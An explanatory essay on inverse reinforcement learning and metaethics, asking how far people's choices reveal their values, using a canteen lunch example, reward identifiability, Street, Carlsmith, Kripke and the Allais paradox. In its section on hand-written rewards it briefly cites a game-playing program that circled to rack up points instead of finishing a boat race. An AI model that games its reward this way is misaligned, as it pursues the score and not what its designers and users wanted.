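# Observed choices as evidence of values in inverse reinforcement learning, and the limits of that evidence

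## What inverse reinforcement learning infers from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent might be a taxi driver, a physician, or a person showing a robot how to fold a shirt. An analyst records the agent's behaviour, then looks for numbers to assign to situations or actions so that an agent seeking high numbers would behave roughly as recorded. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, with engineers supplying the numbers and a program learning the behaviour by trial and error.

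Inverse reinforcement learning matters outside robotics because, if the rewards it infers reflect what people value, a machine could learn human values by watching human choices. How reliably choices reveal values depends a good deal on how often, and in what way, people choose wrongly. But some limits on the inference hold even for an agent who never errs, and they are easier to see when mistakes are set aside.

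### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Ordinary and inverse reinforcement learning both model decisions as a Markov decision process. A state describes the agent's situation, such as a car's position and the traffic around it. An action is something the agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action and represents what the agent wants. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, or with what probability. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the discounted rewards.

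Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting the reward function that an agent is optimising from its behaviour, assuming that behaviour is already optimal. They gave algorithms for an analyst who knows the agent's whole policy, and another for the more realistic case of an analyst who has only a finite set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two motives in that paper: to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function that engineers could use to train a machine to do the same job.

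An engineer who only needs a task done can copy the policy directly, which is called imitation learning. But a reward function is usually shorter to state than a full list of what to do in every state, and it can still be useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) on a simulated four-legged "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, an ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while an ant trained on a reward function that IRL had recovered developed a new crawling gait.

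### Choice, preference, value and reward

The argument about IRL depends on distinguishing choices, revealed preferences, values and reward functions, which everyday speech runs together. Suppose an office canteen offers cake and fruit at the same price, and a woman takes the cake on Tuesday. That is a choice, an event anyone present could record. If she takes cake most days, an observer can infer a ranking of cake above fruit, which is her revealed preference. Her values are what she cares about, and they set the standard by which some of her choices can be mistakes. If she cares about keeping her blood sugar steady and regards Tuesday's cake as a lapse, her values favoured fruit that day even though she took the cake. The reward function is the analyst's device for assigning numbers to the options, say 1.39 to cake and 0 to fruit. An analyst may intend it to represent her revealed preference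 or her values, but no one can tell from the numbers alone which of the two it has captured.

Economists were inferring rankings from choices long before computer scientists were. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she bought, and if her purchases meet certain consistency conditions, an economist can represent them with a utility function. IRL also derives a numerical scale from choices, but it accounts for how today's action can change tomorrow's options. It usually treats choices as partly random too, since people do not do the same thing every day.

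### From lunches to numbers

Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour first causes problems when choices vary by chance. Suppose the woman in the canteen takes cake on 80% of days and fruit on 20%. A perfect optimiser with a settled preference for cake would take it every day. If she is a perfect optimiser, she must therefore value the two lunches exactly equally, and the analyst has to conclude, implausibly, that the 80:20 split has nothing to do with what she wants.

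The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better options are chosen more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(b)),

where v(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all the options b on offer, and β measures how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. As β grows, she takes the best option almost every time. Machine-learning researchers call the same expression a softmax, and economists call it a multinomial logit.

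For two options the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms leaves

v(cake) − v(fruit) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β = ln 4 / β.

With β = 1, the inferred gap is ln 4, or about 1.39 in favour of cake. With β = 2, it is about 0.69, because a smaller difference in value is enough to produce the same split if her choices follow her values more closely. With β = −1, which describes someone who tends to take the worse option, the inferred gap is about 1.39 in favour of fruit.

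The record of lunches does not determine which of these values of β is correct. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note that the scale of the reward cannot be distinguished from the "temperature" of choice (the inverse of β), and they follow standard practice by setting the temperature to 1. A gap of 1.39 then measures her liking for cake in units of the noise in her choices. This convention is harmless for many purposes, but it also fixes the sign of β as positive before any lunches are examined.

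The inferred numbers do some real work. Suppose the canteen adds yoghurt, and on days when the cake has run out she splits evenly between yoghurt and fruit. The formula then gives the three options weights of 4, 1 and 1, so she should take cake on two thirds of the days when all three are there. She may never have faced that menu before. (The estimate also needs a decent number of lunches. Seven cakes in ten days give a gap of 0.85 at β = 1, and nine in ten give 2.20.)

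### The same formula in econometrics

Econometricians reached this formula independently and explained the fruit days differently. Daniel McFadden used it in the 1970s for single choices, and in 1987 John Rust, the co-author of the 2026 survey, extended it to decisions over time in a model of when to replace a bus engine. Models like Rust's are called dynamic discrete choice models. In them, each option carries a small random bonus that the agent can see and the analyst cannot, and the agent takes the option that is best with its bonus included. If the bonuses follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the analyst sees the agent choose each option with exactly its Boltzmann probability.

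On that reading, the woman never errs. She wanted fruit on one day in five. In maximum-entropy IRL, the version most common in machine learning, she instead earns a bonus for behaving randomly. Rawat and Rust say they are puzzled about why anyone would want that. In Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the same formula represents departures from the best option as errors of optimisation.

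Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the first two readings are mathematically equivalent. With matching conventions, the same reward function yields the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour under both, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish the unseen bonus from the taste for randomness. Bayesian IRL differs from them over long sequences of decisions, because it computes future value as if the agent will make no errors later, but all three coincide for a one-off choice like lunch. An economist and a computer scientist can therefore fit the same curve to the same data and disagree about whether the fruit days were mistakes.

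### Rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well

Even with β fixed and unlimited data, the reward function is not identifiable, meaning that the behaviour and the assumptions together do not determine it uniquely. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives their condition for a policy to be optimal when rewards attach to states. In every state, the action that the policy picks must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. In the crudest case of degeneracy, every state has the same reward. All states are then equally valuable, so every policy meets the condition, and this reward function is consistent with any behaviour.

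Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Assuming Boltzmann choice rules out the constant reward more directly, because an agent with equal rewards everywhere would pick each option equally often, and the woman in the canteen chooses some lunches more often than others.

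A subtler ambiguity survives. Ng and two colleagues described it in 1999 under the name of potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, a "potential", to each state. Then replace the reward r(s, a) by

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state. The agent gains the potential of the state she is in and pays, at a discount, for the potential of the state she is heading to. Over a whole sequence each payment cancels against the next day's gain. What remains depends only on where she started, which no action of hers can change, so her policy stays as it was.

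Very different rewards can predict the same choices, as the lunch example shows. Suppose that cake leaves the woman sluggish at the next day's lunch, that fruit leaves her fresh, and that γ is 0.9. On one account, she just likes cake. Cake is worth 1.39 to her, fruit is worth 0, and she doesn't mind feeling sluggish. With β = 1, she takes cake on 80% of days. Applying a potential of 2 to the sluggish state and 0 to the fresh one gives a second account. The reward for cake drops by 1.8 to −0.41, the reward for fruit stays at 0, and she gets 2 extra points at every lunch she begins sluggish. On this account, she slightly prefers fruit as food but eats cake because she enjoys the sluggishness that follows. She still takes cake on 80% of days, whichever state she is in.

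More data will not help, because with two states and two actions there are four rewards to find, and her behaviour supplies only two independent numbers, the frequency of cake in each state. The two missing numbers are the potentials. Kang, crediting earlier proofs by Magnac and Thesmar and by Cao and colleagues, gives the general theorem that under Boltzmann choice, with the transition probabilities and the discount factor fixed, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping.

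### What can narrow the ambiguity

Some questions can be answered without resolving the ambiguity. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all the rewards consistent with the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. In both accounts of the canteen, for example, the discounted total for someone starting fresh is about 13.9 higher for a lifetime of cake than for a lifetime of fruit.

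The reward functions in the set can predict different choices when the environment changes. Suppose the canteen switches to a lighter recipe, so that cake no longer makes anyone sluggish. If the woman just likes cake, she will still take it on 80% of days, but if she wanted the sluggishness, only the reward of −0.41 for the cake itself remains, and her rate will fall to about 40%. To predict which will happen, an analyst has to pick one reward function from the set, and there are two main ways to do so.

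Econometricians usually assume that the reward for one action, called the anchor, is known in every state. The anchor is often "do nothing" or an outside option, and fixing its reward uniquely determines the rest of the reward function. Kang describes this as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", and they have the stronger case when the goal is to forecast behaviour in a changed environment. If the analyst sets the reward for fruit to 0 in both states, the result is the first account of the canteen, in which sluggishness does not matter, whether or not that account is true. If it is false, the model still fits every past lunch perfectly but predicts 80% under the new recipe when the correct figure is 40%.

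The alternative is to observe the agent in a second environment. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. In the canteen, a few months of choices under each recipe would be enough. The agent must want the same things in both environments, and the environments must differ enough. With limited data, the possible error in the reward depends on how much the transition probabilities differ. The method is also often unavailable, because nobody can rerun a patient's treatment or a city's traffic with different transition probabilities.

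Both remedies also assume that the analyst knows what the agent believes about the consequences of her actions. Most models treat her beliefs as accurate, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust consider it a strong one and cite work on professional tennis players who serve suboptimally, apparently because they misjudge their chances.

A good fit does not show that the assumed choice formula is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the maximum-entropy model can exactly fit any policy that gives every action some probability. If the agent chooses in some other way, the analyst still recovers a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

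### Why anyone would learn values this way

One alternative to inferring a reward function is to write it by hand, but engineers have found this hard even for modest tasks. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as an example and notes that engineers often spend considerable effort adjusting a reward function until the optimal policy is the one they want. A mistake can lead to unintended behaviour. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It went in circles, scoring well, and never finished the race.

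Demonstrations avoid some of this, since people can often do what they cannot specify. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function had to capture how travellers trade off factors like traffic, distance, hills and scenery, which nobody could have specified by hand. The resulting recommendations improved the team's measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

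Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people actually want, took up the idea for the same reason. A reward for everything people care about is presumably much harder to write than one for a boat race, and a capable system would exploit whatever the reward left out. Stuart Russell, Ng's co-author in 2000, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines should start uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the main evidence of those preferences.

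IRL's success in engineering supports this proposal less than it might appear to. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough for an apprentice driver. But a machine that acts for people in situations they have never faced has the same problem as the analyst after the recipe change, because rewards that fit all past behaviour equally well begin to imply different choices. Predicting what people will choose is also easier than helping them. An analyst who assumes β = 1 and one who assumes β = −1 will make identical predictions about the woman's lunches, including the two-thirds share for cake once yoghurt is on the menu. But if each builds a machine to bring her the dessert she values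 more, one machine will bring cake and the other will bring fruit.

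## What it means to say that departing from a judgment would be a mistake

The two analysts in the canteen predict the same lunches but disagree about which ones are mistakes. The record of lunches cannot settle this, because a mistake is a departure from a standard and the record does not include the standard.

On the mistake view of correctness, a person's judgment is correct if and only if departing from it would be a mistake. Several theories share this view at their core, and people who disagree about a great deal else can accept it because it commits them to so little. If the woman judges that she should have fruit today, her judgment is correct exactly when settling on something else would be a mistake, but the view doesn't determine whether it would be.

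### What the formula leaves open

"If and only if" means that two things go together, without implying that either explains the other. Sometimes correctness explains the mistake. Writing 54 for seven times eight is a mistake because the answer is 56. With conventions the explanation can run the other way. Driving on the left is right in Britain only because driving on the right there leads to trouble. Philosophers call this a Euthyphro question, after the dialogue in which Plato's Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) asks the same question about values, namely whether people value things because they are valuable, or whether things are valuable because people value them. A third thing, such as the person's whole outlook, may instead explain both the correctness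 and the mistake.

The formula also doesn't specify whose standard counts. Suppose the woman cares only a little about her blood sugar, but would care a lot if she understood what diabetes does to people, and her doctor thinks health matters whether or not she ever cares about it. Tuesday's cake may be fine by her present values, but it is probably a lapse by the values she would have after ideal reflection, and it is a lapse by the doctor's standard whatever she thinks.

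The formula is about judgments, but inverse reinforcement learning works from acts, and an act can depart from a correct judgment or follow a mistaken one. Someone who types "teh" knows how to spell "the" but mistypes it. A chess player who leaves her queen undefended has usually done what she judged best, but her judgment was wrong. These cases are easy because nobody disputes the standard, although even in chess the standard depends on the player's goal, and giving away the queen is a good move if she is trying to let her nephew win.

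Extending the formula to acts causes a further difficulty, because many choices are right without their alternatives being wrong. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, borrows an example from Sartre about a young man torn between staying with his sick mother and joining the Free French. The young man may decide to join without thinking that someone else in his position would be mistaken to stay. If the woman correctly judges that either lunch would do, choosing either one doesn't depart from her judgment, and an 80:20 split between them contains no mistakes.

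A mistake in this sense need not be foolish or blameworthy. Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, describes a holidaymaker who plans a trip to the shore because he believes, on good evidence, that workers have cleared last year's hurricane damage. They have not, so his plan is mistaken even though it makes sense.

### Mistakes on one's own terms

Sharon Street, the philosopher whose theory Greif criticises, proposed in a 2008 paper that a fact is a reason for someone to act when the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint" of that person's other judgments about reasons. She calls this view metaethical constructivism. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, classes it as subjectivist because it makes a person's reasons depend on what she in fact values. Street answers the Euthyphro question by saying that things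 are ultimately valuable because people value them. But she also holds that people are wrong about their reasons all the time, by the standard of their own other judgments.

A judgment withstands "scrutiny" in this sense if it follows from the rest of what the person values, given the facts and certain rules that anyone must follow to count as valuing anything. This scrutiny is not a psychological process. One of the rules concerns means and ends. Suppose Joe claims that he must be home before midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and sees no reason to catch it. Street would deny that Joe is really judging that he must get home, rather than say that he has made a bad judgment.

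Street illustrates error with two imaginary organisms, one that consciously values only its own survival and one that consciously values only its own death. Neither value is a mistake, because neither organism has another value to judge it by. But if the first organism takes a poisonous plant for food, it still has a reason not to eat the plant. Eating it would be what Greif calls an instrumental mistake, which comes from getting the facts wrong. An ordinary chess blunder is the same kind of mistake. Creatures with several values can also err by holding a value that is mistaken by the standard of their other values.

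Street's example of that second kind of error is a smoker, Alex, who enjoys cigarettes and also cares about his long-term health. He has a view of the right trade-off between the two, but that view can be wrong. If he badly wants to finish projects in his seventies that require good health, he may be underestimating how much his health matters to him.

What Alex should do depends on which of his values we start from. He should give up smoking if we start from health, but stop worrying about living long if we start from the pleasure of smoking. Street argues that we should start from the values a person holds most strongly, because those are more truly the person's own. Greif objects that she has not justified this rule. Someone who reasons from his weaker value may reason badly, but he is still valuing something, so the rule cannot be a condition of valuing at all. It looks like a substantive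 norm, which Street's theory was supposed to do without. This is a serious objection to her claim that the theory is purely formal. It is a weaker objection to the more modest idea that a person's own values can count against some of his choices, since anyone who already accepts that stronger concerns outweigh weaker ones can still use that idea.

Regret raises a different problem, because values change. Greif, adapting an argument by Gary Jaeger, imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets having joined. If he knew all the relevant facts at the time and held no values that told against joining, then on Street's theory he had no conclusive reason to stay out, and his regret now is incorrect. A sixty-year-old smoker could be in the same position. If he understood the risks at thirty and cared nothing for his later years, he made no mistake then, however sorry he is now.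 His regret is correct only if, at thirty, he already cared enough about living to sixty-five. A claim that someone was mistaken by their own standard therefore has to specify when they held that standard.

### What a better-informed self would want

One way to avoid tying the standard to a particular date is to use the values a person would have under better conditions. On the view the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The process might give her all the relevant information, let her reflect calmly and at length, or remove biases she would rather not have. On this view, the answer to the Euthyphro question is that the idealised attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than being a response to value it already had.

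The view fits a lot of ordinary talk about error. Carlsmith's examples include a man who dotes on a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, and a man trapped under a boulder who cannot bring himself to cut off his hand, though he would want himself to do it if he could step back and think. A smoker who would wish to stop if he could vividly imagine emphysema is a similar case.

Carlsmith has treated this view as roughly his best guess about value, but he doubts that it can do what people want from it. He contrasts human beings with a robot that maximises paperclips because its programmers wrote that goal into a particular slot. Someone could make the robot cleverer while keeping the goal fixed, and could count anything that failed to serve the goal as a mistake. They wouldn't need to idealise the robot to learn its values, because they could read the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people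 have no such slot, so idealisation has to turn a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions into values, with nothing to check the process against.

Whether a departure counts as a mistake therefore depends on which process of idealisation is chosen. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns altruists into egoists. Does an altruist's idealisation include reading it? Before reading it she regards it as close to brainwashing, but afterwards she would regard it as a revelation. If her actual attitudes determine which processes are legitimate, she cannot be wrong about their legitimacy, yet people are often torn about this and can be wrong. If her idealised attitudes determine it, the account is circular, and an effective brainwasher could leave her sincerely endorsing the brainwashing.

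Adding information does not clearly help. A being that knew everything relevant would need a mind so unlike a human one that its projects might make no sense to the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself like this, with a brain the size of a galaxy, warning him that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead of something he cannot understand. He sees no obvious fact about whether the warning is right relative to him.

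Carlsmith allows that different processes might converge, or at least overlap enough for some choices to count as mistakes. Hardly any plausible version of him, for example, would devote its resources to eating bricks. That kind of overlap may be enough for the case of the man under the boulder. It is less likely to help in the canteen case, since some people who know everything about blood sugar still decide that the cake is worth it. Carlsmith thinks the ideas that survive are mostly that people can make instrumental mistakes relative to what they already value, and that they can choose which hypothetical selves to listen to. He thinks some of those choices create values rather than discover them.

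### Calling someone else's values mistaken

Both accounts leave some people beyond criticism. The standard example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who knows all the facts and whose values consistently favour torture. Street accepts that this Caligula is not making a mistake, but finds the conclusion uncomfortable.

Allan Gibbard's expressivism offers a way to call someone mistaken without appealing to anything outside human attitudes. On Gibbard's account, to judge that something is "the thing to do" is to plan to do it, and people can plan for situations they will never be in, including being somebody else. Kurth explains how this makes room for innocent mistakes. Suppose Ann considers what to do if she were Ben choosing a holiday, and settles on the mountains. She also decides that if she were Ben and doubted her own judgment, she should follow an adviser Ben trusts, who recommends the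 shore. If Ann remains confident in her direct answer, the mountains, she can grant that Ben's plan to go to the shore was well formed and still hold that it is wrong.

Steve Daskal argued in 2009 that this fails for people whose whole outlook is askew. His example is Mortis, a psychopath who prefers to murder and trusts only the advice of an idealised, equally murderous version of himself. Anyone who plans for being Mortis, with his preferences and advisers, will apparently plan to murder, at both levels. Kurth replies that people also assess planners. Because they plan together, they need a view about whose judgment deserves trust, and for Gibbard this depends on having a normal mental constitution as well as on knowledge and calm. When people find judgments monstrous, they may take what Gibbard calls a parochial stance and give those judgments no weight. They can then say, among themselves,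 that Mortis is mistaken.

Kurth tentatively suggests that Street could say the same about Caligula, but Street would then have to give up the idea that the standard is Caligula's own. Gibbard concedes that nobody can specify the right kind of mental constitution without settling by fiat basic controversies about how to live. Settling them this way seems acceptable for condemning murderers. But an observer who did so to decide which of a stranger's lunches were choices and which were lapses would be reporting her own plans for the stranger's life.

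Realists think that some judgments about what to do are correct independently of anybody's attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* contrasts this with constructivism, which derives correctness from what people believe, desire or choose rather than from a prior and independent normative reality. For a realist, Caligula errs because cruelty is wrong, even if his values are coherent. Realism leaves more room for error than the other views, since a whole society could be wrong together, and so it gives the weakest assurance that what people do reflects what is worth doing. This relates to Street's main objection, which is that if natural selection shaped human values for reproduction, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched independent truths.

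### Savage corrects himself

The accounts divide in an instructive way over a famous case in which someone declared his own preference an error. Maurice Allais, a French economist, disputed the foundations of decision theory with the American statistician Leonard Savage at a colloquium in Paris in 1952, an encounter that *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls classic. Allais's problem asks for two choices between gambles. Slovaronline's *Allais paradox* gives them with these amounts:

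- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.
- Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Savage did too, at first. Yet no one can hold both preferences while maximising expected utility, which means giving each prize a number U for how much one values it, weighting the numbers by their probabilities, and choosing the gamble with the larger total. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

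U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.89 U($500,000) + 0.01 U($0).

Subtracting 0.89 U($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.90 U($0) > 0.11 U($500,000) + 0.89 U($0),

and subtracting 0.89 U($0) from both sides gives the previous inequality in reverse. No assignment of utilities satisfies both.

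Savage changed his mind after redescribing the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of the last 89 tickets comes up, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same amount, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On the first eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. So whatever made Savage prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should make him prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He decided that with only those eleven tickets in play he would rather have the certain $500,000, so he reversed his second preference. He wrote in 1954 that in doing so "I have corrected an error", while admitting that the original choice still attracted him. *When Choices Are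 Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) uses as its epigraph a passage in which Savage grants that preferences are entirely subjective and in one sense cannot be in error, but holds that in a subtler sense they can be.

Street's theory gives that subtler sense a clear meaning. Savage's preference for Gamble 4 failed by the standard of other things he accepted, namely his preference for Gamble 1 and the principle that outcomes common to both options should not affect the choice. But he could have restored consistency by giving up any one of the three. He could have switched to Gamble 2, or kept both preferences and dropped the principle, which was roughly Allais's advice. Allais wrote, in a passage quoted in *A Million for Sure*, that people accept the axiom without thinking because they "do not realize all the implications", some of which may turn out to be quite irrational. On Allais's view,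 someone who sees the ticket table and still wants certainty when it is available has nothing to correct.

Idealisation gives no quicker answer, since Savage and Allais both fully understood the gambles and reflected on them at length. Realists can say that one of the two was right about what rationality requires, but they still need an argument for which one. Nielsen and Rehbeck take a more practical approach and let the chooser decide. They count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would not maintain the violation after understanding the full implications of the axiom and of her choices. By that definition, Savage's first answer was a mistake, but the same answer would not be one if the person kept it after understanding the table. They tested experimentally how often people side with Savage.

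### Dispositions to err

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke gave an argument against the idea that enough of a person's behaviour would reveal her rule without a separate standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the book as the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's treatment of rules. Kripke's argument was about meaning, and he used addition as his example.

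Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The teaching handout *Meaning and Rule-Following* defines x quus y as x + y when both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done so far fits both functions. If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. What fact about her makes 125 the right answer?

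A natural reply is that she was disposed all along to answer 125. On this proposal, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked. Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, counts three arguments in Kripke against the proposal. One is that a person's dispositions do not cover every case, because some numbers are too big for anyone to take in. Another is that a disposition is a fact about what she will answer, while meaning addition has consequences for what she ought to answer.

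The remaining argument starts from the fact that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry, so that she would answer 115 to 68 + 57. This is as much a disposition as any other, so if her dispositions fix which function she means, she means one whose value for 68 and 57 is 115, and she has computed it correctly. The same is true of every other mistake she is disposed to make. The proposal was meant to identify the rule she follows, but it implies that no settled tendency of hers could break that rule.

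Defenders usually answer that only her dispositions under good conditions count, when she is rested, attentive and not in a hurry. This rules out many slips. But some people forget to carry even when they are wide awake. To rule out those errors, defenders have to define good conditions as those in which people add correctly, which presupposes that the rule was addition. Philosophers still argue about whether a less circular list of conditions exists.

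A policy in inverse reinforcement learning is also a set of dispositions, so if some of the woman's cake days are lapses, the lapses are part of her policy. The argument from error requires only that people have settled tendencies to get things wrong, so one can accept it without accepting Kripke's sceptical conclusion that there are no facts about meaning of the kind philosophers had looked for.

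### Two notions of human values

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, similarly distinguishes two senses of human values. In the descriptive sense, he suggests, someone's values are just what she would do in various situations, or some fact about the reward systems in her brain. In the normative sense, no such fact settles what her values are. People can change their minds about any particular value, and they can also revise their views about which ways of changing their minds are legitimate. Demski worries that many proposals for teaching values to machines aim at the descriptive sense and settle for a convenient proxy, such as what people say they value or what their actions reveal.

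His main example is correct usage in language. A child learning English hears and reads many errors and has to distinguish them from correct English. Native speakers cannot state all the rules of grammar, the rules they can state have exceptions, and linguists are still working out the rest. Speakers recognise correct sentences better than they produce them, so they can often fix a slip once they notice it. Correct usage is therefore not identical with any known list of rules or body of text, or even quite with what speakers judge to be correct, though all of these are good evidence of it. A program that perfectly imitated human writing would make typos as often as people do. Readers could recognise a program that wrote more correctly than that, which would be impossible if correct usage were simply whatever people write.

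The analogy is persuasive that there is a gap between what people do and what they would call correct, but it is less helpful for judging the size of that gap for values. English speakers agree that "teh" is an error, and where they disagree, a community of other speakers can usually settle the matter. A commenter pointed out to Demski that usage also changes, so some current errors will later count as correct. Demski accepted the point but held that the gap would remain even if English stopped changing today. With values, a single person may be the whole community, and she may be changing over time.

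### Lapses and changes of heart

Greif raises this last difficulty against Street. Suppose Alex's health and his plans for his seventies give him decisive reason to stop smoking. He knows this, but says "To hell with it!" and smokes on indefinitely. He may be underestimating how much he cares about his health, which would be a mistake. Or he may have stopped caring so much, in which case his standard has changed and he is meeting it. His smoking is consistent with either explanation, and Street allows that people can change what they value, or even stop valuing altogether. Greif concludes that unless constructivists have some way to tell the two apart, they are not entitled to say that anyone has ever breached a value in this way.

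That conclusion goes too far. There can be a fact about which story is true of Alex even if no one can tell from his smoking, just as there is a fact about whether the chess player meant to lose her queen. If he still saves for the boat he plans to sail at seventy-five, that is some evidence that his values haven't changed, but it isn't decisive, since he may not have got round to cancelling the savings plan.

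But Greif is right that the theory lacks a test for error, and the bare formula lacks one too. The mistake view allows for error, since a person can value her health and order the cake anyway. If the woman orders cake again on Wednesday, however, she may have lapsed a second time, or she may have decided over dinner that steady blood sugar was not worth the trouble. The formula is consistent with either explanation.

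## The argument from correct judgments to choices as evidence

Nobody has to sort the woman's lapses from her changes of heart one lunch at a time if lapses are rare. When most pupils in a class get most of their sums right, a teacher who has lost the answer key can reconstruct it from their exam papers, without knowing in advance who slipped where. One defence of learning values from behaviour applies the same idea to choices, starting from the mistake view of correctness:

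1. A judgment about what to do is correct if and only if departing from it would be a mistake.
2. People's choices express their judgments about what to do.
3. People are mostly not mistaken, or at least their mistakes do not lean one way.
4. So people's choices mostly match correct judgments, and are evidence of what they value.

The argument shows that choices are evidence of the chooser's values only if the standard of correctness is her own. If the standard is independent of her attitudes, as realists think, the choices she makes without mistake are evidence of what is worth doing, which may not be what she values. Even if the standard is her own, a choice that isn't a mistake may have been between options that are equally good by that standard.

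Premise 1 does not support premise 3, though it can sound as if it does. It defines a correct judgment as one that people would be mistaken to depart from, which is easy to misread as saying that people don't usually depart from it. But the definition doesn't imply anything about how often people make mistakes. The answer to a sum is also correct if and only if departing from it would be a mistake, and that is still true in a class where every pupil gets the sum wrong. So the argument has to rely on premise 3, which is a claim about how people actually behave, to treat choices as evidence.

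### How much one lunch is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes it possible to measure that weight. A choice favours one hypothesis about someone's values over another only if it is likelier under the first, and the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the strength of the evidence. When the woman takes cake,

new odds that she values cake = old odds × P(takes cake | values cake) / P(takes cake | values fruit).

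Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a person values cake more than fruit, and people choose what they value more 80% of the time. The person is then four times as likely to choose cake if she values it more than if she values fruit more (0.8/0.2), so one choice of cake gives odds of 4 to 1 that she values cake more. Each further choice of cake multiplies the odds by 4, and each choice of fruit divides them by 4. Eight choices of cake and two of fruit give odds of 4 to the power 6, or 4,096, to 1.

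The 0.2 in that ratio is the rate at which people who value fruit take cake by mistake. If cake is tempting, that rate could be much higher. In the table, the rate at which people who value cake take it stays at 80%, and only the rate for people who value fruit changes.

| How often people who value fruit take cake | One cake | One fruit | Eight cakes, two fruits | Ten cakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
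| 20% | 4 to 1 for valuing cake | 4 to 1 for valuing fruit | 4,096 to 1 for cake | 1,048,576 to 1 for cake |
| 80% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 8 for valuing fruit | 2 to 1 for valuing cake | about 1.6 to 1 for cake | about 3.2 to 1 for fruit |

At 80%, both kinds of people behave identically, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long anyone watches. At 90%, each choice of cake counts against valuing cake. The mixed record of eight and two still slightly favours cake, but only because the two fruit days would be unusual for someone who keeps giving in. Frequent choices can plausibly count against valuing the thing chosen. For example, someone who smokes every day may well be more likely to wish she could stop than someone who smokes at parties.

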